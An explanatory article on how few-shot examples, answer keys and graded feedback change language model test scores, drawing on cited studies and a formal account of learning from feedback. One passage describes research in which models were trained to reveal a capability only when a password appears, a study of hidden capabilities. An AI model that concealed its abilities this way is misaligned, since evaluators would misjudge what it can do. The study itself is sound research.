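# Few-shot examples versus feedback on earlier attempts in eliciting language model performance

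## What the settings are and what each gives the model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the text it is given before it answers. A tester can give it only the question, put a few solved problems before the question, or mark an earlier attempt and give it the marks. These choices change only the model's input. They matter because people use test scores to judge what a model can do.

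Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do by choosing its prompt (the text it receives), tools, number of attempts or further training. An elicitation setting is the fixed set of conditions for one test: what the tester shows the model, how many attempts it gets, and what it is told and by whom. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

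*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made much of this vocabulary standard. It introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and tested it under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, GPT-3 got an instruction and no examples. The one-shot condition added one solved example, and the few-shot condition added as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens (word fragments) that the model could read at once, typically 10 to 100. Until then, the usual practice was fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown and colleagues conceded that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person asked for a table of 200-metre world records would not know which columns to include.

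Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how testing has since moved from few-shot prompts with three to eight or more examples, to examples with the reasoning written out, to zero-shot questions as developers trained models to follow instructions. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, arrived in late 2024 and do not need the phrase "think step by step". Feedback loops, in which a model receives a judgement of its output and tries again, became common around 2023.

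### One problem in every setting

For example, a tester invents the rule a ⊕ b = 2a + b, so it cannot have been in the model's training data. The test question is 3 ⊕ 4, and the answer is 10.

The zero-shot prompt is just the question:

```
What is 3 ⊕ 4?
```

A capable model may well answer 7. Ordinary addition gives 7, and so does "exclusive or", an operation on binary digits often written ⊕ (011 and 100 combine to 111, which is 7). In either case, the model calculates correctly but uses a different operation from the one intended.

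A few-shot prompt with bare results looks like this:

```
1 ⊕ 2 = 4
5 ⊕ 1 = 11
3 ⊕ 4 =
```

The two results show the output format, a single number after an equals sign. They also narrow down the rule. It can't be addition or exclusive or, because both would make the first result 3. If the operator multiplies each number by a constant and adds the products, only 2a + b fits. Without that assumption, other rules fit too. For example, ab + a + 1 also produces 4 and 11, but it makes 3 ⊕ 4 equal to 16.

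With the steps written out, the guessing stops:

```
1 ⊕ 2: double 1 to get 2, then add 2. Answer: 4
5 ⊕ 1: double 5 to get 10, then add 1. Answer: 11
3 ⊕ 4:
```

These are worked examples, solved problems that show the steps as well as the answer. "Few-shot" covers both this prompt and the previous one, although the model has to infer the rule from the previous prompt and is given it in this one.

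An answer key gives the correct answers to earlier problems and need not include the steps. It can look identical to a few-shot prompt. *EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of problems that models solve in sequence, uses the same wording for both. Its few-shot prompt contains three fixed examples for each type of task, while its answer-key prompt contains the problems that came earlier in the model's sequence. For the operator, 1 ⊕ 2 = 4 and 5 ⊕ 1 = 11 would be an answer key if the model had already been asked those two questions.

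### Feedback on a wrong answer

Suppose the model answers 7 and somebody marks the answer. Graded feedback is a judgement of the model's own attempt, and it can range from one word to a written critique.

The bare comment "wrong" rules out 7 and the two readings that produce it, but it doesn't indicate the rule. A model allowed to keep trying can answer 8, then 9, then 10, and reach the right number without inferring what the operator does. Extra attempts help even without feedback, an effect measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. A gain from "wrong, try again" is therefore weak evidence that the feedback helped unless it exceeds the gain from extra attempts alone.

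Telling the model "The answer is 10" gives it the solution to the tested problem but is weak evidence about the rule, because many wrong rules also turn 3 and 4 into 10, such as adding the numbers and then adding 3, or multiplying them and subtracting 2.

The comment "You did not double the first number" doesn't give the answer, but a model that can still see its own working, 3 + 4, can correct it to 6 + 4. This works only if the diagnosis is correct. If the model had read the sign as exclusive or, it would double the 3, take the exclusive or of 6 and 4, and get 2.

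After receiving feedback, a model can attempt the same problem again (a retry) or use feedback on earlier problems to solve a new one (carry-over). If the feedback on 3 ⊕ 4 is "the answer is 10", a retry requires only copying. On a new problem such as 6 ⊕ 3, where the answer is 15, copying gives 10 and the "add 3" rule gives 12, so both fail. Dou and colleagues tested only carry-over. Their models worked through a sequence of seven problems, reading graded feedback on the earlier ones before attempting the next, and never retried a problem.

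Feedback also has to come from a grader, which can be a person, a program or a judge model. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers, often with a rubric (written criteria for judging an answer to a particular problem). Oracle feedback is produced with access to the correct answer, which each of the three comments above would normally require. Such feedback may be unavailable in ordinary use, since people tend to ask questions whose answers they don't have. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the related point that malicious users differ in the expertise needed to write effective prompts and assess the responses.

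The table shows what reaches the model in each case. The "tested problem" is the one that counts towards the score.

| Setting | The rule | The output format | The answer to the tested problem | The model's own error | Who must supply the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot: the question alone | No | Only if the instruction states it | No | No | Nobody beyond the author of the question |
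| Bare results, as few-shot examples or an answer key | In part | Yes | No | No | Someone with correct answers to other problems |
| Worked examples | Yes | Yes | No | No | Someone who can write out correct solutions |
| "Wrong", then a retry | No, though it excludes plain addition | No | No, though it excludes 7 | That there is one | A grader who can check this answer |
| "The answer is 10", then a retry | In part, from one result | Yes | Yes | The right number, without the cause of the mistake | Someone with the answer to this very problem |
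| "You did not double the first number", then a retry | Yes, if the model can see its attempt | No | Not stated, but easy to work out | Yes | A grader who has the rule and has read the attempt |
| Any of the three comments, then the new question 6 ⊕ 3 | Depends on the comment | Depends on the comment | No | On the earlier problem only | Someone who can grade the earlier problem |

### Bringing out an ability or supplying information

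Suppose a tester invents an operation, ⊕, that doubles the first number and adds the second. However skilled a model is, it can't work out that "3 ⊕ 4" is 10 unless the prompt supplies the rule. The model then does the doubling and adding itself. So when worked examples raise the score, they have supplied information that the model lacked, and the right answer shows that it can follow a two-step recipe.

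Suppose the prompt now states that a ⊕ b means 2a + b, and the model replies "twice three, plus four, which makes ten". A grading program that searches for the numeral 10 marks this wrong. With the two bare results added to the prompt, the model writes "10". The model learns nothing new about the operator from these examples, only which kind of reply counts, so they bring out an ability it already had. The score goes from 0 to 1 in both cases, so the scores alone can't distinguish them.

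LAMBADA is a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues point out that nothing indicates to a standard language model that the answer must be exactly one word, so it also puts probability on longer continuations that make sense. They reformatted the passages as fill-in-the-blank items and put solved ones in front. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot, although a single example lowered the score to 72.5%. Much of the few-shot gain seems to come from the examples showing the model what form the answer should take.

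On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot and 41.5% with a few dozen solved questions in the prompt. Those examples can hardly contain the facts that the remaining questions ask for, so most of those facts must already have been in the weights. The zero-shot score alone therefore badly understates what GPT-3 had stored.

Other tasks are harder to classify. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a skill from scratch, and suggested that GPT-3's position on it varies by task. They did not claim that few-shot prompts teach anything. They argued that the ability to translate must come from training, whereas unscrambling words or using a made-up word after seeing its definition seemed more likely to be new to the model.

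The clearest attempt to distinguish elicitation from teaching concerns fine-tuning, where the weights change. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define elicitation as training that surfaces structure the model already contained, and teaching as training that adds the structure. They note that both can start from the same zero-shot score. In one of their toy cases, a learner has m equally likely candidate rules and sees an example that fits only one of them, which removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. If a model considered 16 meanings of ⊕ equally likely, and only 2a + b made 5 ⊕ 1 equal to 11, that one result would remove 4 bits of uncertainty and the model could then work out 3 ⊕ 4. A model without that rule among its candidates would gain far less from the same example.

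By that standard, the operator is a mixed case. The bare results give the model information about what the tester means by ⊕, but they work only because the model can already generate rules like "double and add".

To separate the two regimes, Donoway and colleagues propose a quantity called excess description length (EDL):

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

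ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. The model's weights are θᵢ₋₁ at that point and θ* at the end of training. L_test is the average number of bits needed to encode the answer to a new question using the finished model. The difference measures how much the model learned that carries over to new cases. If the training answers are random, the difference is zero on average, however long the training runs.

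*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to actual models, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. That is strong evidence that large abilities can sit unused in a model. But testers can't use EDL to classify a gain from a prompt, because EDL requires a training run and a prompt doesn't change the weights.

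Researchers can also use models that they already know have a capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show a capability only when a password appears, so a failure without the password cannot mean that the capability is missing. They did this because people have found latent capabilities in models, sometimes long after release.

Nordby (2025) observes in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* that a prompt which draws out a capability proves that the capability exists, but when a prompt fails, another might still succeed. This holds for an ordinary model, and success is proof only if the prompt did not supply the answer. A model that answers 10 after reading "the answer is 10" has shown only that it can copy, and testing whether it can do more requires a new question, such as 6 ⊕ 3.

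## How worked examples change performance

Since a few-shot prompt doesn't contain the tested answer, a gain from it must come from something else, and the examples deliver several things at once. Take a test in which the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for:

```
What is the capital of Chad? -> LOCATION
How tall is K2? -> NUMBER
Who was Marie Curie? ->
```

The arrow and the single capitalised word show the output format. The labels show that LOCATION and NUMBER are allowed answers, but they don't indicate whether HUMAN or DESCRIPTION is allowed. The two solved questions show that the inputs are short, factual questions. Each question is paired with its label, which shows the mapping, the rule that connects inputs to answers. If the tester also writes out the steps ("a capital is a place, so LOCATION"), the model gets a procedure.

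The third line, "Who was Marie Curie?", is still ambiguous. It is about a human, but a good answer would be a description. Whoever built the test had to pick one label, and the model can only guess which unless the prompt contains a definition or an example of the same type.

### Examples with wrong answers

One way to find out which of these ingredients matter is to spoil them one at a time. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, did this with six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, on familiar tasks such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. A standard prompt contained 16 examples. The model's answer was the label that it considered most probable:

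$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Here x is the new input, the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) are the examples, and C is the set of allowed labels. Min and colleagues called this the direct method. They also ran every model with a "channel" method, which compares how probable the input is given each label. Both methods choose only from C, so formatting errors could not lower a model's score.

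They then replaced the correct labels in the examples with labels drawn at random from C. Most of the benefit of having examples remained, with scores falling by 0 to 5 percentage points, on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Even examples with only wrong labels usually helped. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of its gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, so it was making some use of the pairings between inputs and labels there.

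Changing other parts of the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points for GPT-J under both methods and for MetaICL under the channel method. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method but by at most 2 under the channel method, where the model doesn't have to produce a label. Even random words worked better than no labels, because they preserved the pattern of an input followed by an answer.

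A common explanation is that the examples help the model to recognise a task it already learned in training. Min and colleagues cite an analysis by Xie and colleagues (2022), which treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt comes from. In simplified form:

$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}, x) = \sum_{t} P(y \mid t, x)\, P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

The sum runs over the tasks t that the model knows. The examples change only the last factor, the probability of each task given the prompt. The ability to carry out the task, P(y | t, x), comes from training.

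This explains how random labels can be harmless. Suppose the prompt contains 16 film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and the task must be either ordinary sentiment or reversed sentiment, where "positive" means a bad review. If the learner expects 10% of labels to be mistakes, each correctly labelled review favours ordinary sentiment by 9 to 1, and each wrongly labelled one favours reversed sentiment by 9 to 1. With random labels, about eight reviews favour each task and their evidence cancels out, so the learner keeps its prior belief that "positive" means a good review.

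With 16 wrong labels, the evidence for reversed sentiment is 9¹⁶ to 1, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1. An ideal learner would start answering backwards unless its prior against reversal were even stronger. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested with all-wrong labels did not answer backwards, and they gave the pairings far less weight than this toy learner would.

These results don't rule out that models can learn a mapping from examples. With an invented rule such as the one for ⊕, a model has no prior meaning to rely on, so examples with random results would give it no information about the rule. The 26 datasets contained no such tasks. The models are also old, and GPT-3 was the base version, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. In the condition without examples, the models got little more than the input itself, so the examples provided information about the task that a written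 instruction now provides.

Some later results look more like learning a mapping. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images from materials science. On 506 multiple-choice questions about electron microscope images, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 52.17% zero-shot and 73.52% with 16 examples, while doctoral researchers in the field scored 88.93%. The questions already listed the options and the prompt asked for a letter, so format can't explain much of the 21-point gain. The examples probably showed which visual patterns go with which names. Lai and colleagues suggest that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, but they could equally have supplied it. Repeating the run with shuffled labels would help separate these explanations. The same kind of prompt lowered the score of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

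### Which examples, how many and in what order

A few-shot score also depends on which examples the tester chooses. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) includes two baselines, one that picks the solved problems most similar to the new one and one that picks at random. Picking by similarity did worse than picking at random on six of seven reasoning datasets and no better on the seventh. The largest difference was 67.7% against 76.0%, on a dataset where the model scored 41.8% zero-shot, so similar examples added about 26 points and random ones about 34. On the other six datasets, random examples changed the zero-shot score by about 2 points at most.

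More examples don't reliably help. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) tested six models with zero to five examples on its benchmark of problems that combine logic with arithmetic, and found no consistent trend.

The order of the examples can also change the score. Eight examples can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, each a different prompt, and researchers had reported by 2021 that in-context learning was brittle. A few-shot score from one set of examples in one order is therefore only one of a wide range of possible scores, so careful experiments average over several sets or orders.

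### Why examples stopped helping in mathematics

For several years, worked examples were the standard way to get good mathematical answers from a model. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this still held for newer open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. "Chain of thought" usually means the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH dataset.

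Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in the grading. Popular evaluation programs took the last number in the model's output as its answer to a GSM8K problem, but the zero-shot prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a box. A model that wrote 18 in the box and then added "over 2 days" would get no credit. Worked examples reduced such errors because the model copied their closing phrase. Once Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores, which they had not corrected in that comparison.

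They then applied the corrected grading to every condition and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. Most few-shot scores were no higher than the zero-shot score. When they varied the number of examples, few-shot prompts occasionally scored higher than zero-shot, by around 0.2 points. Solutions written by stronger models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made better examples than the usual ones but seldom raised scores above zero-shot.

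Even with the grading fixed, worked solutions significantly improved three weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. The newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, although it is much smaller than Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, so training seems to matter more than size. A plausible explanation is that the older models could follow a procedure they wouldn't have produced by themselves, while newer ones had already learned it.

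In a further experiment, Qwen2.5-72B did about as well with half of the tokens in the examples replaced by "XXX" as it did with intact examples, and sometimes slightly better. Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models largely ignore worked examples and attend to the instructions.

Worked examples can also make performance worse, as Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They tested three models on GSM8K: Mathstral-7B, which Mistral tuned for mathematical reasoning, and two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They picked 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples at random from GSM8K's training problems and averaged the results over ten runs.

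To separate formatting from reasoning, they extracted answers both with a rule that searched for the dataset's own answer marker and with a follow-up prompt that asked the model for only the final number. They also compared two kinds of examples, the dataset's human-written solutions and solutions with correct answers that each model had written itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For each kind of example, it shows the best result across all numbers of examples and extraction methods.

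| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Human-written examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions, written freely | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| The model's own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

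Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points, even with the most favourable number of examples and grading. Qwen's loss was much smaller. The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's highest score with dataset examples, but its results include a score of 87.6%, only a point below the zero-shot score. Human-written examples raised Llama's score by 13 points, but the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised it by 14. Llama evidently needed a prompt to write out its reasoning before answering.

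Pushkin and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example guides the model to reason step by step, but it also pulls the model towards someone else's style and format and introduces material from unrelated problems. A model that already reasons step by step gains little from the guidance, so the example mostly distracts it.

The results with model-written examples support part of this. The problems come from the same training set, but Mathstral's best score rises from 74.2% to 83.6% when the solutions are written in its own style. Having other problems in the prompt therefore lowers the score only a little by itself, and most of the drop comes from how the solutions are written.

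Distraction isn't the only possible explanation for that damage. A model that imitates terse solutions may reason less. Cheng and colleagues noticed something similar in a model from Mistral, which seemed to pick up simplified reasoning from its examples. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish a distracted model from one that has copied a worse method. Either way, the examples affected the model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models ignore them, though that idea may hold for Qwen2.5-72B and not for Mathstral.

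Official model reports have often used few-shot prompts as the standard for GSM8K. Mistral reported 77.1% for Mathstral. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce that score with examples in the prompt, but they beat it by almost 7 points without them.

### Do examples hurt reasoning models?

The three models in that experiment date from 2024, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and are not reasoning models. *Absurd World* includes two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B.

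In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the commentary of a penalty shootout and asked who had won. In some versions they changed the rules, so that a miss scored a point or the lowest total won. The prompt stated the full rules and the answer format. For each ruleset, each model answered 100 questions zero-shot and another 100 after seeing three solved questions under the same rules.

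The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron, got everything right zero-shot. With three examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 88% and 98% depending on the ruleset, and Nemotron between 94% and 100%. Across all 14 models and seven rulesets, the average score fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. Dou and colleagues also found in EvaLearn that some models did worse with few-shot examples.

The comparison is flawed because Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions, including the scored ones, from the half that models had found hardest. This can explain only part of the drop in accuracy. The zero-shot error rate was 5.4%. If all those errors had fallen in the harder half, the error rate there would have been 10.8%, and accuracy 89.2%. The few-shot average was still about 7 points lower. The flaw matters even less for the two reasoning models, because they had made no zero-shot mistakes on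 any question.

So the loss is probably real, but Albright and colleagues say they don't know its cause. They suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the "Q:" and "A:" layout. Another possibility is that the solved answers were shorter than the working the instructions asked for, and the models copied their length.

Some models did better with examples. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 78% to 98% under the rule that the lowest score wins, and Qwen2.5-72B improved slightly on both rulesets in which misses scored. Three examples can evidently make a stated rule easier for some models to apply, even though they add nothing to the rule.

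### When the instructions leave something out

These results suggest the hypothesis that examples help when they convey a convention the instructions omit. A convention here is a choice the model couldn't work out from the task itself, such as the form of the answer or which of two defensible labels counts as correct.

Pushkin and colleagues' experiment provides a fairly direct test of how examples affect output format. When they extracted answers by rule, Qwen scored 3.0% with one example, because 96.5% of its outputs lacked a valid answer in the expected form, and 81.1% with 16. When they used a follow-up prompt to extract answers from the same solutions, Qwen scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with 16. The extra examples only taught Qwen where to put the answer, and its mathematics, if anything, got slightly worse.

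Another version of the prompt included a short instruction describing the answer format in words. With that instruction and one example, Qwen scored 83.3%, higher than with 16 examples and no instruction. The same was true of Llama (79.0% against 78.8%) and Mathstral (72.7% against 72.2%).

Labelling conventions are harder to put into words, and here examples still help recent models. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared zero-shot prompts with four-example prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The tasks were sorting news articles by topic (AG News), sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC-QC), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and detecting irony (SemEval-2018) and sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) in tweets. Each model either answered directly or reasoned first. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with no examples and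 then with four.

| Dataset | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, reasoning first | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 87.8 → 88.6 | 86.5 → 88.2 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 84.1 → 85.0 |
| TREC-QC | 93.0 → 93.6 | 92.6 → 93.6 | 80.2 → 77.2 | 78.9 → 87.0 |
| SST-2 | 94.5 → 96.0 | 95.2 → 96.2 | 92.1 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| SemEval-2018 | 85.4 → 86.7 | 85.5 → 89.0 | 49.1 → 61.7 | 66.5 → 78.2 |
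| iSarcasmEval | 82.8 → 83.9 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 32.1 → 43.9 | 58.6 → 72.2 |

Performance was better with examples in nineteen of the twenty comparisons. GPT-5.2 improved in all ten of its comparisons, by between 0.6 and 3.6 points, though some of these gains are tiny (0.6 points on TREC-QC is three questions out of 500). Qwen3-8B gained around 12 to 14 points on irony and sarcasm.

The instructions already listed the labels and fixed the answer format, so the examples had little to add on either. But the instructions didn't define the labels, and in some of the cases that Guo and colleagues print, a careful human reader could easily choose a different label from the correct one. The correct label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" is Human, and a model that chose Description got it wrong. A story about a Supreme Court case on wine sales counts as Business, while one about a broadcaster's donation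 to the Republican Party counts as World.

Qwen3-8B's zero-shot score on sarcasm is further evidence of this. Guessing randomly between the two labels would score about 50%, but the model scored 32.1%. To do that badly, it must have been applying some standard of sarcasm fairly consistently, and a different one from that of the people who wrote and labeled the tweets. Examples should help with this kind of disagreement.

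But the examples helped only partly. Four of them brought Qwen3-8B to 43.9%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Reasoning before answering, without examples, brought it to 58.6%. Reasoning can't reveal an arbitrary convention, so much of the original problem must have been that the model judged the tweets badly when it answered immediately. Examples and reasoning together brought it to 72.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 82.8% from the same instructions without either, so a stronger model apparently needs less help to guess what the labels mean.

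The only loss in the table, Qwen3-8B answering directly on TREC-QC, may have occurred because the examples conveyed a convention badly. The dataset has six labels, and four examples can show at most four. Guo and colleagues suspect the model relied too heavily on the labels in the examples. But the same model gained 8 points on the same dataset when it reasoned first, so incomplete coverage isn't enough on its own to cause a loss.

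The hypothesis therefore describes where strong models gain most, but it is too narrow as a general rule. Llama-2-7B improved on mathematics because worked solutions gave it steps that it didn't produce unaided, and GPT-4.1-mini improved on a shootout whose rules it had already read. A better version is that examples help when they supply something the particular model lacks, whether a convention or a procedure, and can do harm when they don't. The case for labelling conventions would be much stronger if writing the missing definitions into the instructions made the gain from examples disappear. Guo and colleagues used one fixed instruction throughout, so their results don't test this.

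## What different kinds of feedback tell the model

Unlike worked examples, which don't depend on the model's answer, feedback responds to an attempt, so it can supply what that attempt lacked. How much it supplies depends on its content. Suppose a problem takes five steps, with ten options at each, and only one of the 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations is correct. On its first attempt, the model gets steps 1 and 2 right and the other three wrong.

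| Feedback on the first attempt | Combinations that still fit | Most attempts needed in any case |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 99,999 | 100,000 |
| "Two of the five steps are right" | 7,290 | 46 |
| "The first mistake is in step 3" | 900 | 46 |
| "The first mistake is in step 3, which should be option 7" | 100 | 6 |
| The full solution | 1 | 2 |

The middle column counts the combinations left after each kind of feedback. "Wrong" rules out only the combination that the model tried. The score leaves ten ways to choose the two correct steps and 9³ ways to fill in the others. The position of the first mistake shows that steps 1 and 2 are correct and rules out one option for step 3, which leaves 9 × 10 × 10 combinations. The correction also gives the right option for step 3. The last column gives the worst case for a learner that gets the same kind of feedback after every failure and remembers all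 of it.

### The learning problem

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, set out the general problem behind this example. In each round t, a learner chooses an action Aₜ, which for a language model could be an answer, and receives feedback in words. The action also earns a reward r*(Aₜ) between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. The learner's aim is to keep its regret low. Regret is the total reward it loses over T rounds by not choosing the best action every time:

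$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( R^*_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[r^*(A_t)] \right)$$

The learner works with a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis η is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. In the five-step problem, each hypothesis is one candidate solution and the marking scheme that follows from it.

The learner eliminates hypotheses using a function ℓ(a, o, η), which equals 0 if feedback o on action a is consistent with hypothesis η and is positive otherwise. Xu and colleagues call this function a hypothesis verifier. It checks only whether the feedback so far has ruled out a hypothesis, not whether an answer is correct.

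The difficulty of the problem depends on how long a learner can remain uncertain about rewards. An action can still be informative if two hypotheses both fit the earlier feedback but disagree about that action's reward. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which every action is informative in this sense. Formally, an action a is independent of earlier actions a₁ to aₙ, at tolerance ε, if there are two hypotheses η and η′ such that

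$$D(a_1) + \cdots + D(a_n) \le \varepsilon^2 \quad \text{and} \quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| > \varepsilon$$

Here D(aᵢ) is the average loss ℓ that η incurs on the feedback to aᵢ if η′ is true, minus the lowest average loss any hypothesis achieves on it. The first condition means that feedback generated under η′ would provide little evidence against η. The second means that the two hypotheses still predict different rewards for a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each action is independent of those before it, at some tolerance no smaller than ε.

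An older measure, the eluder dimension, does the same for learners that see only rewards. "Transfer" refers to using the feedback to learn about the reward.

### From exponentially many attempts to two

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a problem with L steps and a set S of options for each step, where the reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

If the learner finds out only whether the whole answer is correct, each failure rules out one of the |S|ᴸ possible sequences, so the learner may have to try them all. The number of sequences grows exponentially with length because each extra step multiplies it by |S|.

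If feedback gives the position of the first mistake, the learner can correct one step at a time. It tries options for step 1 until the reported mistake moves to a later step, then does the same for the next faulty step. With |S| options per step, each step takes at most |S| − 1 failed attempts, so a solution with L steps takes at most (|S| − 1)L failures and one success. For five steps with ten options each, that is at most 46 attempts. Xu and colleagues write the dimension as O(|S|L), meaning it grows no faster than |S|L.

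If the feedback also corrects the first mistake, the learner copies the correction instead of searching for the right option. Any remaining mistake must then come later in the sequence, so the learner can fail at most L times, regardless of the size of S.

When feedback demonstrates all the correct steps, the learner fails at most once before it can copy them, so the dimension is 1 however long the problem is. The demonstration would be the same whatever the learner had answered, which makes it a worked example of the problem being tested.

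Xu and colleagues' example doesn't include a score for partly correct answers, but a similar argument applies. A learner can change one step at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which again takes at most 46 attempts. A bare number can therefore be nearly as useful as an explanation if it rises with every correct step, but a score that stays at zero until the whole answer is right is no more useful than being told "wrong".

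If the problem has ten steps instead of five, the worst case is 10 billion attempts with "wrong", 91 with the position of the first mistake, 11 with corrections and still 2 with a demonstration.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if the feedback lets the learner distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the eluder dimension. Under their assumptions, richer feedback of this kind can't make the problem harder by this measure. They also give an algorithm, HELiX, that retains all the hypotheses that are consistent with the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Its regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, leaving aside logarithms and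 terms for the size of the hypothesis set, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Assumptions that a language model may break

These guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers. The learner must also know what reward each hypothesis implies and recognise when feedback contradicts one. The feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

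Feedback with occasional random errors can meet the last condition, but feedback with systematic errors doesn't. If the true hypothesis can look worse than the best-looking one by up to Δ on average, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √Δ in every round, no matter how many rounds there are. Errors of up to δ in the learner's reward estimates can weaken it by another 2δ per round.

A language model may fail at any of these points. Xu and colleagues mention that it may not choose the best action even if it assumes a given hypothesis, and that its hypotheses may be too similar or may not fit what has already happened. They also conjecture that the usual method, putting all earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt and asking for the next answer, is not guaranteed to work in general. The model may settle on one explanation and never test another.

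In games of Battleship and Minesweeper limited to 20 moves, HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more reward than a version that formed one hypothesis and acted on it immediately. Both used the same model and received the same kind of feedback, so the simpler version evidently could have gotten more out of the feedback. HELiX also uses the model more on each move, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

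Unlike in the worst-case counts, real models don't start with 100,000 equally likely candidates. If a model is undecided between two answers and is told that the one it tried is wrong, it can switch to the other. One-bit feedback should therefore work best when the model is already close to the answer, and poorly when it has no good candidate.

The transfer eluder dimension is also not a lower bound on difficulty. It can be infinite when feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the rewards for the others, even though the learner only has to take that action.

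### More informative feedback in practice

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested these levels directly by having models revise answers that contained deliberately inserted faults. When a comment said only that a problem existed, the models fixed about 3 to 10% more cases than with no feedback. A comment that identified the problem raised the gain to 6 to 17%, and one that explained how to fix it raised the gain to 9 to 32%. The ranges overlap, but their order fits the theory. The smaller of the models benefited more from feedback.

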